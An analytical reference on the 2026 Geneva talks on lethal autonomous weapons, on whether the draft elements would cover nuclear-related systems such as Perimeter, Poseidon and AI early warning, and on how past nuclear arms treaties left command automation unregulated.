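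Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the US delegation rejected the term "human control" at the March 2026 session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Opponents of the term argued that it does not appear in existing international humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that the test should be whether a safeguard meets the problems of this century, and many others found the American phrase too weak. Varella places the refusal in the context of a dispute a few weeks earlier, when the Pentagon pressed the AI company Anthropic to drop its ban on using its models for fully autonomous weapons. The timing fits, but she cites no statement by the delegation that connects the two.

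By September, the chair, the United States and Türkiye were all using the phrase "control and human judgement". The word order was probably part of the compromise, because "human" now clearly describes the judgement but less clearly the control. Italy told a preparatory meeting for the next review conference, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that people could exercise control and judgement "directly or indirectly". France and many of the campaigners still read the text as confirming that humans exercise control over the systems.

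Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to design and development and to ethical considerations from the final version, and narrowed its scope from all international law to international humanitarian law. It also lists predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the words removed. None of these words is in the December draft, so delegations must have added them in 2026 and then taken them out. Compared with that draft, their removal is a smaller loss than it seems, but the removal of design and development is a real one because engineers decide much of what an operator can later foresee or stop.

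### Reviews, testing and accountability

Under the December draft, states should review the legality of LAWS before deploying them, and again when a change significantly affects how a system identifies, selects or attacks targets. The adopted text includes legal reviews, but the group ran out of time to agree on reviews of modified systems. The United States and France said this work was unfinished. This matters because a software update can change how a weapon selects targets long after lawyers have approved it.

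The draft also called for tests, realistic simulations and training, so that operators and commanders would understand what their systems could do. States were to reduce bias in data sets and automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. In September the chair slightly relaxed the requirement on understanding, from ensuring that people understand a system, which is hard to guarantee, to ensuring that they are able to understand it.

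The draft was firmer on accountability. Under it, states and individuals remain responsible at all times for their decisions about LAWS, because responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. States must hold individuals accountable through a chain of human command, suppress violations, and have internal procedures to investigate incidents. On 3 September the chair reworded some of the closing paragraphs to allow for differences in national obligations. He cut one to what he called its essence, so that it would not interfere in internal matters.

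### How much the consensus is worth

The report is dated Friday, 4 September 2026, but delegates finished in the early hours of Saturday, after the chair proposed on Friday evening to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the Stop Killer Robots coalition, complained that the text had been "substantially diluted in the last hours", The Straits Times reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Austria, which supported the outcome, also said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

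Türkiye, a sceptical government, explained on the last day how it understood the elements it was accepting. It said they create no new obligations, and that "must" binds each state only as far as its existing obligations go. For Türkiye, these do not include Additional Protocol I, which it has not joined. It also said that control and human judgement do not set a new legal standard or require constant human control at every phase, and that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a legally binding instrument.

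France, which is far more open to a treaty, also reminded colleagues that the text was not a treaty. The elements therefore show what wording governments can tolerate, but they are weak evidence of what any government believes the law requires. Human Rights Watch listed all the losses but still judged the elements a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

### The case for a treaty and the case against

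In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). A year later, 76 states held this view, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties.

Austria argued that the technology was spreading too fast for more discussion and that, without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. It said another mandate to deliberate would not resolve the points left open in September. South Africa also wanted a negotiating mandate, but warned against moving the talks to another forum, where they might lose states with different security interests. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument and was open to combining it with political commitments.

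The ICRC goes further than most governments. The ICRC (2026) wants to keep the existing elements and add a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, which excludes, for example, a civilian building that soldiers have occupied. Stop Killer Robots also wants to prohibit systems that target people, and systems that humans cannot meaningfully control.

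Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It maintains that international humanitarian law already applies in full, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. It wants the group to remain a forum for discussion. The US delegation praised the definition and the paragraphs on human judgement, and asked for a multi-year mandate, with more sessions each year and technical subgroups, to work out how existing law applies. But Reuters reported that both governments prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

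India called the elements a strong and carefully balanced foundation but wanted enough time for further deliberation. It fears that rules might stigmatise new technology or hamper legitimate research, and it noted that countries face different security conditions. China welcomed the report and supported continuing to develop rules within the Convention, under a mandate acceptable to all. That position commits China to very little and leaves others to take the blame for refusing a treaty. Israel, the United States and Russia opposed the push for binding rules at the November conference, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters.

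### The General Assembly's parallel track

No single government can block a resolution of the UN General Assembly. The Assembly has used its votes mainly to press the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and to widen the debate. All the texts described here deal with autonomous weapons. A separate resolution, 80/23, covers AI in nuclear command.

In resolution 78/241, of December 2023, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. A year later, in resolution 79/62, it called for informal consultations in New York. These took place over two days in May 2025 and were open to every UN member, including the roughly one-third that have not joined the CCW. They covered ethics, human rights and the risk of proliferation as well as IHL, but because they were informal, they could not adopt anything. In resolution 80/57,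 of December 2025, the Assembly urged the CCW parties in Geneva to complete the elements with a view to future negotiations.

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament before the full Assembly votes, voted on the latest text on 29 October 2026. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports 163 votes in favour, five against and nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

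The resolution that received 163 votes calls on the CCW to advance to negotiations on "an instrument" but does not specify that it must be binding, so a government could vote for it and still prefer guidelines. Supporters of a treaty often cite that vote, but the figure of around 100 countries that Reuters gave for the November conference is a better measure of support for binding rules. The 76 states had taken a narrower and firmer position because they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this particular text.

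### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE had recommended that the Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Two proposals for a negotiating mandate were already circulating. One came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had drafted the other as a possible compromise.

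| | Task | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Negotiate | 25 days | Draft protocol in 2027 |
| Peruvian chair's draft | Negotiate | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | Draft protocol by 2028 |
| Adopted mandate | Elaborate, by consensus | 2027–2028 | An instrument, without prejudging its legal nature |

The group will also make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on a verb that Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* translates as "develop". This change need not affect the work, since delegates can draft the same paragraphs under either verb. The omission of the word "protocol" is more serious, because under the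 rejected proposals, consensus on the text would have produced a draft treaty. Now the parties must agree first on the text and then on its legal nature, and any one of them can refuse at either point.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots, which had warned that a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources", called the outcome watered down. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

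In September, Panama had also raised the possibility of using Article 8 of the Convention, under which a majority of parties can have a conference called. The 70 parties that have said they are ready to negotiate are a majority, so they could probably get a conference without American or Russian consent. But if the conference followed the Convention's usual practice of consensus, the same governments would raise the same objections.

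## Would the draft rules on autonomous weapons apply to any nuclear system?

The elements that governments accepted in September 2026 would not cover any weapon with a nuclear warhead, because the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) deals only with conventional arms. But they might apply to parts of nuclear command if governments ever lifted that limit, and they might already cover conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces.

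Six cases cover most of the range: an AI classifier in early warning, a decision-support tool that recommends options, an automatic launch system such as the Soviet and Russian Perimeter, the Russian nuclear torpedo Poseidon, an uncrewed bomber able to carry nuclear weapons, and a conventional autonomous weapon that hunts missile submarines or strikes warning sites. The draft rules would cover a system only if it is a conventional weapon (the scope test) and it identifies, selects and engages a target without a human operator intervening (the function test). The clause numbers below come from the December 2025 draft. In the final report, the characterisation is paragraph 25.

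### The scope test

In UN drafts, square brackets mark wording that delegations have not agreed. In December 2025 the GGE on LAWS, the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), still had brackets around the first words of its characterisation, which described a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) "within the scope of the application of the CCW". "Scope of application" is the heading of the Convention's Article 1, which deals only with kinds of conflict. Read literally, the phrase therefore specifies the conflicts in which the characterisation applies, although most readers would take it to mean conventional weapons only. The limit to conventional weapons still rests on the Convention's title and Article 8.

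The phrase was still in the paragraph that South Africa read aloud on 31 August 2026 to propose a change, according to a United Nations transcript. The chair presented the adopted report the following week and spoke of a characterisation "within the framework of the CCW", another transcript shows. Neither phrase is needed to exclude nuclear weapons, because the group's mandate confined it to the Convention's objectives and purpose.

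The wording could matter more later, because the mandate of November 2026 left the instrument's legal form open. A protocol would have to concern conventional weapons, but governments could give a political declaration any scope they agreed on. If they chose a declaration, a phrase tying the characterisation to the CCW would be the main basis in the text for excluding nuclear weapons.

Clause I.1.C makes the characterisation provisional by allowing for later modification and "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". The clause excludes nothing by itself, and nuclear-armed states do not need it to exclude their warheads. They could find it more useful for conventional or dual-use equipment, such as a bomber or an underwater drone. Varella (2025) suggested in *Make It or Break It*, commenting on an earlier version, that governments worried about covering some weapons by accident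 could address this in an exclusion clause. Modification could also widen the characterisation, but any one government could block that.

A few paragraphs of the draft do apply to nuclear weapons, because they restate law that covers every weapon. Part II says that international humanitarian law (IHL) governs all past, present and future weapons, which closely follows the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion. It also repeats the Martens clause, which protects civilians and combatants under custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no treaty applies. These paragraphs change nothing for nuclear command, since the same rules already applied.

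### The function test

Without the limit to conventional weapons, whether the characterisation covered a nuclear system would depend entirely on what the system does. None of the characterisation's verbs depends on what the weapon carries, and a United Nations transcript records that Nigeria praised it for being "technologically neutral".

The group argued for two years about the word "identify", which it dropped in May 2025 and restored that December. Some delegations took it to mean working out what a target looks like, and others recognising an object that fits a description people have supplied. Varella reports that the Red Cross feared the first, narrower meaning would exclude the many autonomous weapons that cannot write their own target descriptions. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, records that the chair added clause I.1.A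 in response. Under it, a system stays within the characterisation even if a person has set the parameters of the target. A system therefore only needs to recognise an object that fits a supplied description, which most modern sensors with suitable software could do.

"Select" is the more demanding verb and, for the Lieber Institute, the core of the definition.

All three verbs have the same object, "a target". A drone that hunts tanks recognises a tank, picks it and attacks it. Automation in nuclear command mostly detects events instead, such as a missile launch or an explosion at home, and any weapons fired in response are aimed elsewhere. The machine may influence whether and when a state attacks without choosing the target.

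By September 2026 the characterisation also had a sentence on targets that people choose in advance. It leaves out a system when the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out an attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. On 1 September, delegates discussed whether those people must also determine when the attack happens. The United Nations transcript shows five positions:

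- The chair had suggested adding "and the moment of engagement".
- Israel wanted to delete this, because the critical judgement is complete once a person has chosen the target.
- The United Kingdom preferred "circumstances" of engagement, which Norway supported, and the United States proposed the timing of the attack.
- China objected that since the First World War some weapons have waited passively until something sets them off. Their operators cannot know the moment, so the chair's addition would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition.
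- Singapore would have asked people only to take the "anticipated circumstances" into account, since nobody controls the weather or the enemy.

Norway also read the exclusion narrowly. In its view, one particular vehicle qualifies, as does one convoy moving down a road, but three known combatants in different parts of the battlefield do not. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair's explanation on the last day was looser because it did not require the members of a group to be close together. The delegates' examples were vehicles, combatants and old passive weapons, but the same distinctions determine how the wording would apply to a nuclear launch system.

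### Warning and decision support

An AI classifier in early warning examines infrared or radar signals and labels them as a missile launch or as something else. It fails the function test because the characterisation requires a combination that includes at least one weapon, and a classifier is not a weapon. It recognises missiles but does not select or engage targets, and officers and a head of government come between its output and any use of force. It would still fail the test if the rules covered nuclear weapons.

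The same classifier could fall under the elements if it also served a conventional weapon. American infrared satellites provide data for both missile defence and nuclear warning. An air-defence battery that selects and fires at crewed aircraft on its own would meet the characterisation, and a warning program that supplied its tracks might count as one of the components "operating together" with it. The United Nations transcript of 1 September shows that South Africa supported similar wording partly because it covers functions that belong to a broader set of systems. The measures on testing and bias could then apply to software that is also used for nuclear warning. This would be a side effect of sharing equipment, and a government that objected could separate the programs or ask for an exclusion under clause I.1.C.

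A decision-support tool that ranks strike options comes closer to selecting targets. It may compare hundreds of possible targets and put one package at the top of a list, but a person then chooses. That choice is human intervention even if the person takes only a few seconds and follows the machine's advice, because the characterisation does not set a minimum for how carefully the person must consider it.

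Under Clause IV.6 of the draft, states should reduce automation bias, which is among the most serious risks of using AI to advise a President. But the clause applies only to LAWS, which by definition can attack without anyone's approval, so it omits the advisory tools on which people rely most directly. The same gap exists for conventional war, and deleting every reference to conventional weapons from the draft would not close it.

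### Perimeter

The Soviet Union developed Perimeter in the 1970s and early 1980s so that it could retaliate even if an American strike had killed its leaders. The main component is a command rocket, which carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. In flight it broadcasts the launch order to the nuclear forces, so the order can get through after the ground links have failed. In a November 1984 test, a command rocket relayed an order to a heavy missile at Baikonur, and the missile took off. The system went on duty in January 1985.

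David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) relies on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, and describes three conditions for its use. The leadership had to activate the system in a crisis, sensors had to register nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and communications with the leadership had to be lost. The decision then passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who could launch the command rockets. On this account, Perimeter was a semi-automatic system that delegated authority to junior officers but kept a human in the loop.

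American researchers who interviewed former Soviet officials in the early 1990s heard conflicting accounts of Perimeter. Some officials described a system that sensors could trigger on their own, while others said the military leadership had considered a fully automatic design and rejected it. Yarynich's account is the most detailed and fits the long-standing Soviet concern with preventing unauthorised launches, but it describes the system of the 1980s. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Russia has not disclosed how the present version works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the officers in the bunker still have a decision to make.

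Perimeter falls outside the scope of the draft rules because the missiles it launches are nuclear. Its command rocket carries no warhead, but the system as a whole is clearly not conventional.

If the bunker crew decides whether to launch, Perimeter also fails the function test. By June 2026 the draft required a system to act "without intervention by a human operating the system" (quoted in Sari 2026), and the crew's decision would be such an intervention.

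The fully automatic version is harder to classify. It would engage targets without a human operator, and the fact that leaders had switched it on earlier would probably not count as intervention, just as activating a drone does not. But its sensors detect explosions at home, not the silos or cities that the missiles would hit. Planners chose those targets earlier and stored them in the missiles. On the most natural reading, the system triggers the attack but does not select its targets.

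The sentence on specific targets adds a second reason for doubt, because delegates disagree about whether people must also determine the timing of an attack. In Israel's view, a human choice of target is enough, so an automatic Perimeter is not a LAWS. If people must also determine the timing, the exclusion would not cover it, because nobody can know in advance when the sensors will react. The British word, "circumstances", is ambiguous. Soviet planners did specify that the system should act after nuclear explosions and silence from the leadership, but they could not be sure in advance that those signs would indicate a real attack.

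On Norway's reading, the many widely separated targets of a retaliatory strike would not count as one specific group. But each missile has its own particular target, so whether the exclusion applies depends on whether the weapon system is the missile or the whole force. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the main definition covers only systems that select targets, which Perimeter probably does not do. If a future version's software assigned the surviving missiles to targets according to what had already been destroyed, it would be selecting targets in the ordinary sense, and only the scope test would keep it outside the rules.

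The definition covers a drone that hunts tanks but not Perimeter, which could start a nuclear exchange, because it is based on IHL. IHL is largely about whom and what an attack hits, so the Geneva drafters concentrated on the choice of target. The danger with Perimeter is that it might order an attack when there should be none, and the definition's three verbs were never meant to describe that decision.

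### Poseidon

In November 2015, Russian television showed a page about an underwater weapon called Status-6 while covering a meeting between President Putin and military leaders. According to the page, the weapon was meant to hit economic targets on an enemy's coast and contaminate wide areas with radioactivity. Putin presented it publicly in March 2018, and it was later named Poseidon. It is a torpedo roughly 20 metres long, and a small reactor gives it enough range to cross an ocean. Published estimates of its warhead's yield range from two megatons to a hundred. In October 2025, Putin said that a submarine had launched one in a test and that the torpedo's reactor had started.

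Less is known about Poseidon's autonomy than about its size. When travelling deep and fast, it would have little radio contact with its operators and would have to steer itself. It might follow a stored route using inertial navigation and seabed maps, which is demanding to automate but involves few choices. It might also detect pursuers and change course, or wait near a coast. Russia has published too little to show which of these it can do. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) discusses it as an example of uncrewed nuclear delivery. Poseidon is usually called "autonomous", but that does not determine whether it meets the function test, because steering is not one of the test's three verbs. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye made a similar point in September 2026, when it said it understood that the elements do not rule out autonomous navigation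 or self-protection within parameters a person has authorised.

Whether Poseidon passes the function test depends on its mission. If commanders send it to a particular harbour, they have selected the target, and the weapon fails the test however sophisticated its navigation is. In 2018, though, Putin also named aircraft-carrier groups, which move, among its possible targets. If commanders order an attack on one carrier group that they have located, the mission closely resembles the chair's example of a particular formation, so the exclusion probably applies again. If they send the weapon to a stretch of ocean to attack any carrier group it finds, it passes the test because it has to recognise and select a target itself. There is no public evidence that Poseidon can recognise and select targets.

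Putin said in the same speech that the vehicles could carry conventional or nuclear warheads. A nuclear-armed Poseidon is outside the CCW, but a conventionally armed one would be within its scope, because a reactor used for propulsion does not make a vehicle a nuclear weapon. Only a conventionally armed Poseidon that searched for targets by itself would therefore pass both tests, and there is less military reason for that version than for any other.

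The scope test also excludes Poseidon from clause III.7.D, on deactivation and self-destruction. The case for such a rule is much stronger for a nuclear torpedo that is days from its target and out of contact than for most of the weapons the delegates had in mind.

### An uncrewed bomber

The American B-21 Raider is the closest real aircraft to an uncrewed nuclear bomber. The Air Force has allowed for the option of flying it without a crew but has not announced a decision to do so, with or without nuclear weapons. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then commanded the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, said he strongly preferred to have a person in the loop on aircraft with a nuclear role.

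A bomber without a crew is not autonomous if a pilot on the ground chooses the target and releases the bomb by radio link, because a human operator is intervening. The function test is relevant only if the aircraft can find and attack a target after the link fails, or if it never needed the link. A bomber that flies itself to coordinates chosen by planners does not meet the test, because its target is specific, but one that searches an area for mobile missile launchers and attacks those it recognises meets it.

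Whether a system is in scope then depends on its payload. An uncrewed bomber that selects its own targets is a LAWS when it carries conventional bombs, but it is outside the Convention when it carries nuclear bombs, even if the software is the same.

The chair's insistence on capability complicates this slightly, because a government could not escape the characterisation by calling the B-21 primarily a nuclear aircraft. But the characterisation describes a combination of weapons and components, and an aircraft with a nuclear bomb is a different combination from the same aircraft with a conventional one. The better reading is that whether the rules apply to the bomber depends on its load. In practice, the legal review and testing for the conventional role would also examine much of the software used in the nuclear role, which would be an indirect benefit.

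### Conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces

Whether a weapon is conventional depends on what it carries, regardless of its target. With conventional warheads, an autonomous torpedo that hunts missile submarines and a drone that searches for early-warning radars both pass the scope test. They also pass the function test if they recognise and choose their own targets.

Some of this technology is old. From 1979 until the early 2000s, the US Navy had a moored mine called CAPTOR, which recognised submarines by sound and released a homing torpedo at them without human approval. Because submarines have crews, the wording on loss of life would also cover it. China might object that a weapon which waits for a passing vessel is not really autonomous. The CCW's existing protocol on mines does not apply to anti-ship mines at sea, so the new instrument could be the Convention's first rules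 for a weapon of this kind. On land, the Israeli Harpy drone works similarly, circling over an area and diving at radars when it detects their signals.

Recent attacks show that cheap conventional drones can reach nuclear forces. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and struck bombers at several air bases, including types that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said that drones that lost their signal switched to AI, followed a planned route and attacked a designated target. If people had designated each aircraft, the exclusion for specific targets would apply, but if they had given the drones only the silhouette of a bomber and left the software to select the targets, the drones would have been LAWS. Only a small change in software separates the two methods, and an outsider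 could not tell from the wrecked aircraft which had been used.

The elements would cover autonomous weapons that attack missile submarines or warning radars, but would do little about the nuclear danger. Clause III.7.E confines LAWS to military objects, which include these submarines and radars, so it allows attacks on them. Clause III.2 prohibits LAWS whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited "as required by IHL", but lawyers usually apply those words to harm to civilians and civilian objects. A government would have to stretch them to cover the possibility that Russia, after losing a radar, mistakes the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. States rely on missile submarines to survive a first strike, so an autonomous weapon that threatened them could put a government under pressure to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them. None of the clauses requires a commander to consider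 either risk.

The most useful measure is probably clause III.7.B, which covers limits on an operation's target types, duration and area. A navy could use it to keep its autonomous submarine-hunting systems out of the waters where an adversary's missile submarines patrol, or to exclude those submarines from the permitted targets, but the clause leaves that choice to the navy.

The draft rules would probably not cover some cyber weapons. An autonomous program that disabled a warning computer could be as dangerous as a drone that destroyed the radar. Belgium warned on 1 September that adding "lethal force" to the characterisation could exclude weapons without an inherent lethal or kinetic capability, and gave cyber weapons as an example (United Nations transcript). Delegates eventually required a capability to attack in a way that results in loss of life, which a program that only disables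 a sensor would probably lack.

### The results

The table gives this reference's own reading of the draft. No government or UN body has endorsed it.

| System | Scope test: conventional? | Function test: identifies, selects and engages? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI classifier in early warning | No, when it serves nuclear command | No. It recognises launches but selects and engages nothing | No, unless it is also part of a conventional autonomous weapon |
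| Decision-support tool for nuclear options | No | No. A person selects | No |
| Perimeter, with officers deciding | No | No. A person intervenes | No |
| Perimeter, fully automatic | No | Doubtful. It engages, but people have preset the targets | No |
| Poseidon | No, with a nuclear warhead | Only if it searches for its own targets | No |
| Uncrewed bomber | Depends on the payload | Only if it searches for its own targets | Only in a conventional role, and if it selects |
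| Autonomous weapon against submarines or warning sites | Yes | Yes, if people have not chosen the specific target | Yes |

Removing the draft rules' limit to conventional weapons would not change the first three rows. It would mainly affect delivery vehicles that search for targets, and none of these is known to be in nuclear service.

### Nuclear weapons in the Geneva talks

The word "nuclear" does not appear in the December draft or in the titles of the 2025 working papers in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), which cover subjects such as the human element, the meaning of autonomy and draft articles based on IHL. For 2026, UNODA (2026) lists papers from Egypt, Türkiye, the Red Cross and the Human Flag Association, and a summary by the chair. Titles are weak evidence of what a paper contains, and a delegate may well have mentioned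 nuclear command in passing.

Campaigners around the talks have used nuclear weapons mainly as a comparison. Varella lists nuclear weapons with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions as weapons for which states refused to settle for partial rules. She also uses nuclear weapons to argue that a prohibition becomes much harder once armed forces have built their doctrines around a weapon. This is an argument for acting quickly on autonomous weapons, and it includes no demands on nuclear-armed states about their command systems.

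The way the group worked discouraged anyone from going further. On 31 August 2026 the chair asked delegations to avoid political statements outside the mandate. At the same meeting, Russia accepted the participation of non-governmental organisations but said the arrangement would lapse if they made accusations against states (United Nations transcript). An organisation that discussed Perimeter or Poseidon by name would have risked losing its access to the meetings.

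Governments have instead raised the subject in New York, at the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* reports that more delegations than ever raised AI in nuclear command there in 2025. Mozambique cautioned the committee that most of today's safeguards predate algorithmic warfare. In August 2026, Brazil spoke in Geneva for a group of states that included Mozambique, and its statement on human judgement and control did not mention nuclear weapons.

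## Do nuclear arms treaties limit automation in command or warning?

No treaty has limited how much of its nuclear command or warning a state may automate. The US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties that capped or banned nuclear arms covered missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads, and the last of them expired in February 2026. Older agreements on accidents and false alarms are more relevant. Most are still in force, and one from 1971 contains a duty that arguably covers AI, though no government is known to have interpreted it that way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the other nuclear treaties open to all states mainly concern who may have the weapons.

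### Treaties that counted or banned weapons

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union opened in 1969. An interim agreement in May 1972 froze the number of each side's launchers for long-range missiles, in silos and in submarines, for five years. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have limited each side to 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, but the United States never ratified it. The negotiators counted launchers because satellites can photograph a silo or a submarine under construction, and the Soviet Union did not then allow inspectors on its territory. The agreements call such remote sensors "national technical means", and each side promised not to interfere with the other's.

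The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under inspection. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. Russia later argued that American armed drones fitted this definition, and the United States replied that drones are aircraft that return and land. This dispute is the closest a hardware treaty came to addressing autonomy, but the definition depended on whether a vehicle had a crew. A drone flown by a distant pilot would have had the same status as one that chose its own targets. The United States left the treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations (Wired-GOV, *New START Expiry*, 2026).

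The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 was the first to cut long-range nuclear forces. Its preamble, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book* (2010), lists reducing the risk of nuclear war among the treaty's purposes. START again relied on numerical limits, allowing each side 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. It also required the parties to share telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits to the ground during a test flight. Telemetry helps outsiders work out how much a missile can carry and how far, but it doesn't show who can order a launch.

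New START, which replaced it in 2011, shows most clearly why software fell outside. The text, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) publishes as *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, set three limits for each side:

- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers;
- 1,550 warheads on them, with each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry;
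- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not.

Under Article III, a weapon came under the treaty when a specific physical event occurred: a missile when it first left the factory, a silo when workers installed and closed its door, a submarine's launchers when the submarine was launched, and a bomber when its finished airframe came out of the building. Satellites could observe many of these events, and the parties had to notify each other of changes, but rewriting the program that assesses a missile alert involves no such physical event.

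Inspectors went to missile, submarine and air bases to confirm the declared numbers and types of weapons, and to count the warheads on a deployed missile. None of the purposes listed in Article XI concerned launch-control computers, communications or warning centres. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the main parts of the treaty's Protocol cover definitions, data, conversion and elimination, notifications, inspections, a consultative commission and telemetry. Article II left each party free to decide the composition and structure of its forces, and Article V allowed modernisation. A government could have used software to replace every officer between the warning sensors and the missiles without exceeding any of the treaty's limits.

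Negotiators had good reasons to leave command out of the treaties, besides the difficulty of observing it. An enemy who knew how a state authenticates its launch orders could more easily block or forge them, so no government wanted inspectors near its authentication equipment. The negotiators were also worried about other things, mainly the size of the forces and how well they would survive an attack.

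New START did address procedure in Article VIII, which required a party that decided its own actions might "lead to ambiguous situations" to take measures to increase confidence and predictability, such as giving advance notice of raised readiness. A government planning to switch on an automated launch system during an exercise could have used this article to warn the other side. But each party judged for itself whether its actions were ambiguous, and it could choose measures other than advance notice.

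### Poseidon and the clause on new kinds of arms

In March 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons, and American officials and analysts asked which of them New START covered. The treaty covered intercontinental missiles, so it applied to Sarmat, a silo-based missile, and Avangard, a gliding warhead carried on one. According to the Luxembourg Forum's *Who wants a nuclear apocalypse today?*, American inspectors had already examined Avangard at its base. Poseidon and the nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik did not fit any of the treaty's categories.

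For such cases, Article V allowed a party that believed "a new kind of strategic offensive arm" was emerging to raise it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where American and Russian officials discussed how to carry out the treaty. The other party did not have to agree that the treaty covered the weapon, or stop developing it during the talks. TASS quoted Anatoly Antonov, then Russia's ambassador in Washington, as saying the new weapons were "not a subject matter of the treaty", though Russia was willing to discuss them in a wider dialogue on strategic stability. NTI's *Russia's New Nuclear Weapon Delivery Systems* (2019) accepted that the new kinds would need separate negotiations and argued that extending New START would buy time for them. The two governments extended the treaty until 2026, but those negotiations produced nothing. After the October 2025 test, the Russian military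 analyst Igor Korotchenko described Poseidon's position outside the treaties as one of its key features in TASS's *Poseidon tests to push US to abide by New START*.

Autonomy played no part in this dispute. Poseidon was outside New START because it is neither a ballistic missile nor a bomber, and putting a crew aboard would not have changed that. If Russia had agreed to include it, each torpedo would presumably have counted towards the limits, and Russia might have had to exhibit one to American officials, as Article XI required for new types. The treaty would not have required Russia to stay in contact with a torpedo under way or to be able to recall it. Similarly, the counting rules in Article III applied to heavy bombers with or without a crew.

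### Since New START expired

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records that on 22 September 2025 Russia offered to observe the central limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The United States did not reply, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that this left no legally binding limits on the strategic weapons that the two countries deploy.

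Russia's Foreign Ministry says the parties are "no longer bound by any obligations or symmetrical declarations" under the treaty, according to TASS. Axios reported on the day the treaty expired that officials had discussed observing its limits informally. But Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said on 17 February that he knew of no agreement to do so, RFE/RL reported.

No treaty cap on strategic nuclear weapons was in force between October 1977, when the SALT interim agreement lapsed, and December 1994, when START took effect. SALT II never entered into force. For part of that period both governments kept to the SALT numbers as a political choice, until President Reagan abandoned them in 1986. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* is therefore wrong as a matter of law when it calls the current lack of a treaty cap the first since 1972.

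New START set no limit on automation, so its expiry removed none. The expiry did end the exchange of data, the right to inspect, the clause on ambiguous situations and the commitment not to interfere with satellites used for verification. Infrared satellites that watch missile tests also give warning of attack, so that commitment arguably protected some warning equipment. Without it, a government has one less legal objection if another state jams or dazzles these satellites.

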